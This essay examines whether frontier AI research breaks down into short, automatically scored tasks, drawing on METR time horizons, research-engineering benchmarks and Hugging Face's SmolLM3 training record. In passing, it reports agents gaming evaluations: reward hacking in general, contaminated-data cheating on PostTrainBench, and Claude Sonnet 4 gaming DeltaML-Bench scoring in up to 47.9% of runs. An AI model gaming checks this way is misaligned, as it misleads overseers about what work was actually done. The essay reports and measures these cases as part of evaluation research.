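# Whether frontier AI research can be broken down into benchmark-sized tasks

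## What it means for research to split into small tasks

Frontier AI research is the work of making the most capable AI models better, from the first ideas and experiments to the full-size training run. AI systems now do a growing share of it, and they do best on short, self-contained tasks that a program can score. People disagree about whether AI systems could take over all of the research, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is essentially a long series of such tasks. If it is, being good at the tasks is most of what doing the research requires. But AI systems could keep improving at the tasks for years without overcoming the difficulty of research if that difficulty lies elsewhere, for instance in fitting the parts together or deciding what to work on.

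A company builds a frontier language model in stages. Its staff gather and filter data. They also choose the model's architecture (the arrangement of its computations) and training settings, mostly through experiments on much smaller models. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component to see what it contributes. The next stage, pre-training, is the largest and most expensive, and in it the model learns to predict general data. In post-training, further rounds of training shape the model's behaviour and skills, such as following instructions or writing working code. Throughout, engineers write the software that keeps thousands of processors busy, monitor the training run for faults and test the resulting model.

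The AI systems that help with this are agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a code editor and rented processors. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold or harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A task is checkable when someone can judge its result easily and reliably, usually by running a program. *The Horizon Gap* defines a task as a desired end state together with a criterion for completion. By that definition, "reduce the error rate on this test" is a task, but "make the next model reason better" becomes one only when somebody decides how to measure it.

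### Four claims inside one

The statement that AI research breaks down into benchmark-sized tasks sounds like a single claim. It contains at least four:

1. The work splits into nearly independent pieces, so that someone can finish one without knowing much about the others.
2. Each piece has a cheap and reliable check.
3. The solved pieces, put back together, add up to the better model.
4. An agent can do the splitting itself, without a person to hand it the list.

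Any of these can hold while another fails. Suppose ten teams each find a change that cuts the cost of training by 5%, and each team measures its saving soundly. If the savings multiply, together they cut the cost by about 40%. If several of the changes fix the same inefficiency, the total may be little more than the 5% that each team found alone, even though the pieces were separate and every measurement was sound.

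Benchmarks make it easy to overlook the claim about who does the splitting, because the benchmark's author has already chosen the question, prepared the data, set the goal and written the scorer before an agent starts. A high score is evidence that agents can solve tasks of that kind, but little evidence that they could have split the research into those tasks themselves.

### Simon's rooms

Herbert Simon described systems of nearly independent pieces in general terms in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem in such a system behaves almost as if the others were absent over a short period, but over a long period it depends on the others, though only on their aggregate state.

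His example is a perfectly insulated building divided into rooms by walls that leak a little heat, with each room divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After some days, the whole building has one temperature. Heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j at a rate rᵢⱼ per degree of difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large values of r fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix of these rates, and no value outside the blocks is larger than some small number ε. Once each room has settled, one temperature reading per room is enough to describe how the building behaves.

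A research project with this structure would be easy to divide among teams. The people working on training data could ignore the people working on the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's weights) for weeks at a time, and then exchange a summary. How far frontier research has this structure depends on the size of ε. Simon wrote that only a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, and that how small a fraction depends on how close an approximation one demands. He also believed that such systems are common in nature and in society. In his economic example, most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumption is an exception, with strong links to nearly all of them. Training data may play a similar part in a language model, since every later choice builds on what the model learned from it.

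The two time scales matter as well. By analogy, a task that lasts a few hours covers only the short period, when the parts of a project look as separate as the rooms. The parts' effects on each other, like the slow leakage through the walls, would show up only over months.

### The arithmetic of chains

Suppose a project is a chain of n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p. If the failures are independent, the project succeeds with probability pⁿ. For twenty steps at 90% reliability, that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. So an agent can be good at every step and still usually fail at the project. This fits what METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with performing any one of them.

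If the agent can check each step and try it up to three times, a step fails only when all three attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.1³, or one time in a thousand. Step reliability rises to 99.9%, and the chain succeeds with probability 0.999²⁰, about 98%. In general, with k attempts per step, the chain succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ. The agent's success rate on a single attempt hasn't changed, so all of the improvement comes from recognizing failed attempts and retrying them.

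Simon made a similar calculation in his parable of two watchmakers. Each builds watches of a thousand parts, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being interrupted while adding each part. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down, so he completes only about 44 watches per million attempts. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts each and completes nine out of ten attempts at a subassembly. Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon then applied the point to problem solving, using a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. Blind search takes some fifty billion billion trials on average, but only five hundred if each dial clicks faintly when it reaches its correct setting. A scoring program provides the same kind of feedback on a research task.

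How far the result falls below 98% depends on where the check is placed and how good it is. The table shows results for the same chain, twenty steps at 90%, under different assumptions.

| Arrangement | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| No check, one attempt per step | 12% |
| Perfect check after each step, up to three attempts | 98% |
| Perfect check only at the end, up to three attempts at the whole chain | 32% |
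| Check after each step that misses one error in five, up to three attempts | 64% |
| Check after each step that misses half of all errors, up to three attempts | 34% |
| Perfect check, but a step that fails once fails every time | 12% |

The last row drops the assumption that errors are independent, and there is some evidence on how far that assumption holds. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes in its notes how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the variable third, three attempts with a perfect check raise the overall success rate from 50% to about 63%, compared with 88% if failures were independent.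 Retrying therefore helps, but considerably less than the formula predicts, because some tasks are beyond the agent.

Checks are also not always sound. Agents sometimes score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR has several people review suspicious runs before it publishes a number. Retrying makes the problem worse because each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check.

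Checks also matter in training, because reinforcement learning, the method behind many recent gains, rewards a model for results that a program can verify. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check automatically, and warned that it may not extend to other work. An agent can retry a checkable task today, and its developer can train the next model on it. Much of the argument about automating research therefore depends on how much of research can be checked.

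### How long a task can agents finish?

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, set the early pattern for research engineering benchmarks. In each of its seven environments, an agent or human expert gets a machine, a working solution with room for improvement, and a scoring function, and tries to raise the score. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the designers aimed for problems on which most human experts can make progress in a full eight hours. The tasks are open-ended in that participants can choose their own methods, but the goal and scoring function are fixed from the start.

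The paper version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) then combined RE-Bench with HCAST, another collection of tasks, and 66 new short tasks. It proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To measure it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where it has no reliable times. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than the agent's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

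METR counts only coherent units of work that cannot be trivially divided, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The typical long task is more like debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault. An agent with a longer time horizon can do more connected work at once, which reduces the need to split research into smaller tasks. However, METR's human testers start each task without prior context, as a new hire would, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do what an experienced member of a research team does in an eight-hour day.

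The first paper estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few hard tasks left. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used in the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% success at task lengths for which there are hardly any data.

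On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update that adds tasks much longer than the old ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. His source is a report in The Information, so the working week is best treated as a rough figure.

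The update also includes tasks that call for judgment, on which models did much worse. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. Designing an evaluation means picking a question worth asking and working out how to score the answer. This is close to what a benchmark's author normally does for the agent when splitting research into tasks.

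In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate therefore seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

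Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between two and thirty minutes, so going from three minutes to thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same holds for the parts of a larger job, splitting five hours of work into half-hour pieces helps an agent a lot, but splitting those into three-minute pieces helps little and leaves more pieces to coordinate.

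A more basic objection concerns the choice of tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of them extremely unrealistic, and METR's own list of differences from real work supports him: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few require the agent to economise on a scarce resource. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks select for cut-and-dried problems because they need mechanical scoring. These objections don't refute the growth, but they limit it to tasks that can be scored automatically, and the two sides disagree about how much of frontier research consists of such tasks.

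### The two views

One side holds that research seems indivisible mainly to people who look at the finished result. The daily work consists of cleaning data, launching runs, and finding and fixing what breaks at larger scale. Most of these tasks take a few hours each and clearly succeed or fail. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* that great ideas are rare and that the field advances between them through persistence. On this view, agents can supply that persistence because they can run in parallel, discard failed attempts, and handle longer tasks every few months. Combining their results is another engineering task that can be scored.

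The other side argues that the hardest part of research lies outside the small tasks. Most choices in building a frontier model affect most of the others, as Nathan Lambert argues from his own experience building models. The final test is a full-size run, which even a rich company can afford only a few times. Strong research groups differ from weak ones in knowing which experiment to run, which good-looking result to distrust and when to stop, and nobody has a way to score that judgment. If they are right, agents that solve ever longer scored tasks would speed up the part of research that is already fast, but the rest would still limit progress.

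## Jack Clark's case that AI research is mostly engineering

Clark gave the fullest version of the first view on 4 May 2026, in issue 455 of his newsletter Import AI. He sees a more than 60% chance that AI research and development will happen with no human involved by the end of 2028, meaning that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor unaided. He gives a 30% chance for 2027. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current way of building AI has a basic deficiency that only human invention can fix.

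### The argument

In Clark's account, researchers take a system that works and scale up some part of it, such as the data or the computing power. When something breaks at the new size, they find an engineering fix and scale up again. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) or mixture-of-experts (a design in which only part of the network runs on each input). Clark thinks debugging accounts for most of the progress in between. Much of the remaining work is rerunning old experiments with different settings, and software can choose the settings too.

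Many of these jobs take a person a few hours, and the best agent Clark cites had a time horizon of about twelve hours. An agent can also split a larger project among other agents and supervise them. Clark concludes that AI systems could advance AI even if they are fairly uncreative, though more slowly than if they had new ideas.

Clark thinks AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but says it is unclear how much of AI research it can automate. He hasn't seen an AI system produce a radical new idea. He also expects smaller models to train their own successors before frontier models do, because frontier models cost far more and take the hard work of many people.

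Clark's forecast doesn't quite fit his argument. If uncreative systems were enough, full automation should arrive about when the engineering skills do. But Clark gives 2027 only a 30% chance because he thinks research needs some creativity and unorthodox insight, which AI systems haven't yet shown in a major way. His 60% therefore partly assumes that they will show it by 2028. His evidence for that is thin and comes mostly from mathematics. In one project, mathematicians tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which they thought was interesting.

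### The evidence from benchmarks

Most of the essay is about benchmarks. These are the main ones, with the scores Clark gives.

| Test | What the agent does | Scores in the essay | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fixes reported problems in open-source software | About 2% (late 2023) to 93.9% (2026) | Software tests |
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | Runs a paper's code and answers questions about the output | About 21.5% (September 2024) to 95.5% (December 2025) | Known correct answers |
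| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine learning competitions offline | 16.9% (October 2024) to 64.4% (February 2026) | Competition leaderboards |
| PostTrainBench | Post-trains a small open model to do well on one benchmark | 25–28% (April 2026), against 51% for human-tuned models | That benchmark's test set, with a language model looking for cheating |
| Anthropic's CPU test | Speeds up the code that trains a small language model | 2.9 times (May 2025) to 52 times (April 2026) | Running time |

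SWE-bench leaves out the decision about which problems are worth fixing, and its scores have become hard to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that people had checked. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). If Clark's 93.9% is a score on SWE-bench Verified, the model failed only about 30 of the 500 problems, so it passed at least 50 of the flawed ones. It may have remembered some of the expected fixes, since the audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for its flagship model, doesn't include SWE-bench in its coding results. It does include newer tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra scores 57.9%.

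Clark presents *CORE-Bench* (2024) as a test of implementing whole papers, but the agent receives each paper's code and data. It must install the right software, run the code and find the right numbers in the output. The tasks come from 90 papers whose code was available on Code Ocean, a site for research code packaged to run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this choice because it favours projects that are already reproducible.

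Much of the jump to 95.5% came from the harness. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (October 2025), GPT-5 scored 26.7% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own harness. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues ran the newer GPT-5.4 in two harnesses, and it scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. They also found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer already present in a file. After they corrected these and added new tasks, the best agent scored 100%, so it could do the tasks without the shortcuts.

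They also found that five agents passed 93% of their runs but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and that this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. This finding matters more for chains of tasks than the previous one, because a researcher with a new result has no answer key, like the one on CORE-Bench, to show which runs to retry.

MLE-Bench uses competitions from the website Kaggle, so the competition's organiser has already framed the problem.

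The CPU test is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic reports the scores. A person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast and would speed it up further with more time, so a 52-fold speed-up doesn't equal the work of thirteen researchers. The program is small and runs on an ordinary processor, so the agent doesn't have to coordinate thousands of chips. Gains on the test are also easy to verify, and Clark warns that the same property makes writing kernels, the low-level code that runs an operation on a chip, unusually well suited to AI.

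### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of the five to the work of a frontier company. It gives an agent a base model (one that has had only pre-training), a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 processor, but no starter code or training data. The paper repeats this for four base models and seven benchmarks, and compares the results with the developers' own post-trained versions of those models.

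Clark says agents achieve about half the improvement that people do. The base models start at 7.5%, so a score of 28% is 47% of the way to the official models' 51.1%. But the base models reach 18.1% without any training if the prompt includes a few worked examples, and measured from there, 28% is only 30% of the way. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach a score of about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. They think further gains will be harder and probably require reinforcement learning, learning from stronger models or new methods.

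The human baseline is also an awkward comparison, because the official models have to be good at many things, while the agents train for one benchmark at a time. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling (writing correct calls to software tools), compared with 67% for Google's own version. Some agents cheated. The judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, for contaminated training data in 12 of its 84 runs. Flagged runs receive the base model's score.

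Agents have since closed much of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. The base model scores 4.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol's version scores 36.5%, and the official version scores 44.8%, so GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 79% of the official version's improvement. Its version is better than the official one at function calling (93.5% to 84%) but much worse at creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%).

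Developers have also begun to train agents for this work. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, collected 350 complete records of agents running training experiments, and had the open model GLM-5.3 judge each decision in them. Fine-tuning GLM-5.3 on all of the records raised its score on six PostTrainBench tasks from 36.6 to 45.6, and fine-tuning it only on the decisions it had judged good raised the score to 48.2. So a model can learn at least some of the judgment that goes into an experiment, if the experiment has a clear goal. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce such training tasks in large numbers.

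### Real research repositories

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, August 2026) is a test built from the code of real machine learning papers. In each of its 48 tasks, the agent gets a paper with its code, dataset and published result, and has to beat that result.

GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4% of six-hour runs with a standard scaffold. It succeeded in 33.9% with a scaffold that explores many approaches and backtracks from failures, and in 49% when runs with that scaffold could last twelve hours. But the median task showed no improvement in six of the eight combinations of model, scaffold and time limit. Claude Sonnet 4 gamed the scoring in up to 47.9% of its runs with the standard scaffold, though the auditors found no gaming by either model with the other scaffold. Both models date from 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

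Moukpe and colleagues picked their tasks from about 380 recent papers that had public code and a well-defined measure of success. Workers spent 15 to 20 minutes on each repository and dropped it if the data was missing, the training wouldn't start, or a full run would take more than a day. About one in eight remained. Clark argues that agents can take over the debugging that fills a researcher's day, but this procedure removes many of the repositories that need the most debugging.

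### From the tests to the whole job

Naam's objection that benchmarks favour problems a program can score applies, at least partly, to all of these tests. Rank and colleagues acknowledge this and say post-training is well defined because standard tests can measure the improvement directly.

Clark knows that every benchmark has flaws, and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them. That works when the flaws are unrelated. Suppose each test gives a score sᵢ = a + b + eᵢ, where a is the ability to do the whole job, b is an error that all the tests share, and eᵢ is an error specific to that test. Averaging n tests shrinks the test-specific errors by a factor of about √n but doesn't change b. If agents are better at work that a program can score than at other work, b is positive in every test, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

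Broader tests are more informative, and the broadest so far supports Clark. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that narrow benchmarks fix most of the system in advance and leave the agent to tune the rest. Each of its six tasks covers a whole layer of AI development, such as pre-training, the engine that serves a model to users, or cluster management. The agent gets minimal starting code and 4 to 12 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks, while the other ten agents averaged less than half its overall score. However, the human-built systems are general-purpose software, whereas the agent could tailor its own to one set of machines and one score.

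Even here, the layers don't have to work together. The agent pre-trains its own model, but the next task starts from one of Meta's Llama models and the one after that from a version of GLM. The mid-training task, which comes between pre-training and post-training, does test a link between stages. The agent prepares a model for a round of reinforcement learning that it doesn't control, and Zhou and colleagues score the model only after that round. The agent has to work out what will help later, and every experiment takes time from the main training run. Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human recipe on this task too, which is some evidence that agents can plan for the next stage when that stage is fixed.

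Agents seem weaker at changing strategy. On PostTrainBench, all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and spent their time adjusting data and settings. Zheng and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lim and colleagues (2026), whose agents could repair code and rerun training but rarely revised their first strategy in response to the results.

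### Objections and a narrower claim

The AI researcher Herbie Bradley made the main objection to the essay, which The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* summarises. He expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists, but not to choose research directions or plan a long-term agenda that reaches a distant goal through a series of achievable breakthroughs. Planning such an agenda is a form of decomposition that the five benchmarks don't test. Bradley grants that one can treat research as a search and spend more computing power on it, but he thinks there are so many possibilities that the speed-up would be modest without creative shortcuts. Clark replied that this is what he is uncertain about. He is confident about engineering and has the least evidence about ideas that change the field, but he expects major changes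 even if only the engineering improves.

Another reader estimated that the best researchers he knows spend about 20% of their time carrying out experiments and 80% choosing them. If a fraction f of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). That factor is only 1.25 if f is 20%, but it is 10 if f is 90%, which is closer to Clark's picture of the field. Both the reader's estimate and Clark's picture are impressions.

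A third objection was that an AI's plan for the next model would have to beat the plans of human teams using the same AI. Clark answered that if the AI's models were better all round, there would be little argument about releasing them. His answer covers releasing a finished model, but a company has to decide which plan gets its computing power before anyone knows which model will be better.

Dean Ball makes a narrower claim in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of whom look for efficiency gains within the current approach while 200 investigate new approaches. Agents take over much of the first group's work and let the second group test its ideas far faster. Ball thinks agents are still unreliable at running experiments over several days and often fail altogether at coming up with interesting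 hypotheses and research agendas. He also expects dividing computing power among projects to be much harder to automate than coding, because people settle it through argument and office politics.

The benchmarks support Ball's claim better than Clark's forecast, since the 800 people in Ball's example do roughly the kind of work the benchmarks sample. How much faster AI would then improve depends on how many gains are left to find. Ball starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that each company improves its efficiency by about 400% a year. With ten times as many researchers, that might become 4,000%, but Ball thinks this unlikely and also considers 800% and 480%. In his most pessimistic case, the agents find only what people would have found anyway, but sooner.

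## Putting tested parts together: SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Nathan Lambert's objection

Ball's cases differ in how many efficiency gains agents find. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open language model Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), doubts that finding them is the hard part. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together in one model. He thinks agents are good at a different skill, improving a single number.

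### Lambert's argument

In the essay, Lambert argues against the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds a better successor, faster each time. He agrees that models are becoming central to building their successors, but he expects friction to use up part of every gain, so that progress will look more linear than exponential.

Lambert's example of the narrow skill is Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent edits training code to lower a model's test loss (its average prediction error). Lower loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. Post-training scores are closer to real skills, but Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge there is in the last 1 to 3% of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at other tasks. He bases this on his experience as a practitioner and gives no measurements. If he is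 right, PostTrainBench leaves out most of the difficulty, since its agents train models for one benchmark at a time.

Optimising several metrics is harder than optimising one, for the same reason that completing a long chain of steps is harder than completing a single step. If a change that raises one benchmark score has an independent 90% chance of not lowering each of eight others, it has only a 43% chance of lowering none of them. An agent could instead maximise a weighted sum of the nine scores, which is a single metric, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

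Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. He cites Amdahl's law from computer architecture, which implies that automating 90% of the work makes research at most ten times as fast. If N agents share that 90%, the speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.9/N), so ten agents give a factor of 5.3 and a hundred give 9.2. Agents built on the same model also tend to have the same ideas. If 100 agents each picked one of 100 equally likely ideas at random, they would cover about 63 of them, and fewer if they tended to favour the same ones. Lambert writes that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but that few people could come up with 300 tasks a day for them. He thinks AI models that manage other agents will soon have the same problem.

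Lambert agrees with Clark that engineering is already becoming automated, and he expects agents to take over training settings, small experiments and even some architecture decisions. He doubts that this will replace top researchers soon or produce the next new approach to AI. He recalls that AutoML promised automatic search for architectures and settings when he was a doctoral student, but never changed his job. That precedent seems to me a weak guide to today's methods, since AutoML systems searched a space that people had laid out, whereas agents can rewrite the code.

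### How the SmolLM3 team tested its choices

In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, describes how it built SmolLM3. It trained the model on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 384 H100 processors for about a month. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, but the playbook is still useful here because it includes the mistakes, which technical reports usually leave out.

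The team started from a design that already worked and changed one thing at a time. If a change helped, or brought some other benefit without doing harm, it became part of the baseline for the next test. In most of these tests, the team trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 50 or 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the final amount. The team ran more than 100 ablations, which, together with debugging, took 161,280 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

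Ten yes-or-no choices have 1,024 combinations, but this procedure needs only ten tests. As a result, it can't find two changes that help only when made together. Hugging Face acknowledges that components often interact in nonlinear ways and that nobody has the computing power to test every interaction.

The shortcut seems to have worked for the architecture. The team removed position information from every fourth layer, stopped the model from connecting unrelated documents that shared a training sequence, and exempted the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) from weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. The last idea came from OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. A test model with all three changes did about as well as the baseline, so these parts behaved much like Simon's rooms. It was a fairly easy test, though, because the team wanted the changes for long texts and stable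 training, and only needed them not to hurt performance on short texts.

### What broke at full size

Four faults appeared only after the team launched the main run.

| Fault | First sign | Why the ablations missed it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared storage evicted parts of the 24-terabyte dataset during training | Training speed collapsed within hours | They used smaller subsets of the data | Copy the data to every machine and keep a loaded spare |
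| The data loader built an index that grew with the number of training steps | Speed kept dropping sharply | They had far fewer steps | Switch to the loader behind SmolLM2 |
| The replacement loader read long files in order, so one bad file could fill a batch | The loss became noisier | They used the other loader | Shuffle the data in advance |
| Two processors sharing a layer started from the same random numbers | Benchmark scores lagged after 1 trillion tokens | They contained the same fault | Correct the random seeds and restart |

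The third fault came from the repair of the second. The fourth forced the team to abandon about two days of otherwise smooth training.

SmolLM3 didn't fit on one processor during training, so the team split its layers across pairs of processors, a method called tensor parallelism. Each half of a layer should start with its own random weights, but a bug gave both processors the same seed, which made the halves correlated. The loss curve looked fine, but the model scored lower on benchmarks than the smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 had at the same stage. The team then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split, and only the split version fell behind. Resetting the run and debugging used 46,080 processor-hours, about a tenth of the project's total.

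The 3-billion-parameter ablations had used the same split, and their results had made sense. An ablation measures the difference between two models, so it can't detect a fault that affects both equally. If q is the baseline's quality, c the gain from a change and d the damage from the bug, the test compares q + c − d with q − d, and the difference is c, the correct gain. Only a comparison with a model that didn't have the bug could reveal d. SmolLM2 was such a model because it had fit on a single processor and didn't need to be split.

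The subtraction works only if the bug hurt every variant equally, and it may not have. In tests on models with 1 billion parameters, two newer optimisers, Muon and AdEMAMix, reached a lower loss than the standard AdamW. At 3 billion, training with them broke down more often, so the team chose AdamW. Hugging Face suspects that the seed bug may have caused some of those breakdowns but hasn't confirmed it. Correcting the seeds repaired the run but didn't settle whether AdamW was the right choice.

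### Why the parts interfere

Engineers knew about this kind of problem long before language models became large. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google wrote that "changing anything changes everything", because changing one input to a model can change how the model uses all the others. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues retested many published improvements to the Transformer in one shared setting. Most brought no meaningful gain, and most of those that helped were either minor changes or had been developed in the same codebase used for the retests.

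Some modifications have since spread widely. Hugging Face surveyed recent models and found that most use rotary position encoding, which represents a token's position as a rotation, and that many use grouped-query attention, which saves memory when the model runs. So improvements can transfer to other models, but a developer can't assume that a particular one will.

Training settings are one source of interference. The learning rate (η) controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size (B) is the amount of data behind each update. The random variation in an update grows roughly as η²/B, so a team that makes the batch four times as large has to double the learning rate to keep the variation constant. If it tests the larger batch at the old rate, it may reject a good setting. The best rate also depends on the length of the run, so a short test can favour the wrong one. In the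 SmolLM3 team's tests, a rate of 0.0003 did slightly better than 0.0002, but the team chose the lower rate because it judged the higher one riskier over a month of training.

This interference has limits. Hugging Face describes experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which a wide range of learning rates and batch sizes gave results close to the best. Settings that only need to be roughly right are easier to choose separately.

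Data is harder to separate, because a larger share for one kind leaves less for the rest. Earlier research had recommended 25% code, partly because code seemed to improve reasoning in ordinary language. In the SmolLM3 team's ablations, that share significantly lowered scores on English benchmarks. With 10% code, English scores were no better than with none, but the team kept the 10% share because it wanted a model that could program. In earlier projects, Hugging Face had tried two automatic methods for choosing the mixture, and neither beat careful manual tests.

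Later training stages can also undo earlier ones. Hugging Face's release announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), describes a final round of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Scores rose in mathematics, science, coding and several other areas, but fell on RULER, a test of handling long texts. The team traced the loss to an earlier stage that had taught the model to reason. The final round's examples were limited to 24,000 tokens, which didn't help either. The team merged several versions from the final round into one, then took a weighted average of that model (90%) and an earlier version that was good at long texts (10%). This restored the base model's RULER score.

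Other problems appear only at larger scale. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had promising small-scale results with a form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to each other) that needs less compute. Hugging Face cites MiniMax's head of pre-training as saying that larger models showed "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks" and that the company left the method out of its M2 model. MiniMax's early benchmarks hadn't revealed the weakness. Hugging Face's own rule is that a change that hurts a small model can be dropped, but one that helps needs another test closer to full size.

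### Is integration just more testing?

A reader commenting on Lambert's essay at Interconnects asked whether much of research might eventually become tasks that are easy to verify. The SmolLM3 record gives that suggestion considerable support. Training speed, loss or benchmark scores exposed all four faults in the main run, and experiments confirmed the causes of the most puzzling ones. Separate testing had missed the seed bug, but the team found and fixed it within a day of noticing the gap, largely because it had already tested nearly everything else.

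The long-text problem also fits the reply. RULER could measure both the damage and the repair, but the team didn't have it ready for post-training until a few days before the release. Hugging Face considers it a mistake to have started training before the tests were in place.

Openly documented models make such checks easier. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every stage, checkpoint and piece of training data for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Another team can compare its run with theirs at the same stage, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM2. The Olmo team also released 7-billion-parameter models that were each trained by reinforcement learning on a single area (mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks), along with one trained on a mixture. Anyone can use these to measure how much better or worse the mixed model performs than each specialist.

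A bug in SmolLM3's post-training fits less well into a benchmark-sized task. A processing error had deleted every system message (the instruction that sets a model's role) from the training examples. The benchmark scores looked fine, and they didn't change after the repair. The team found the bug only because people asked the model to talk like a pirate and it didn't. A program can easily check for this bug once somebody has thought of it, but an agent looking at the existing scores would have had no reason to check.

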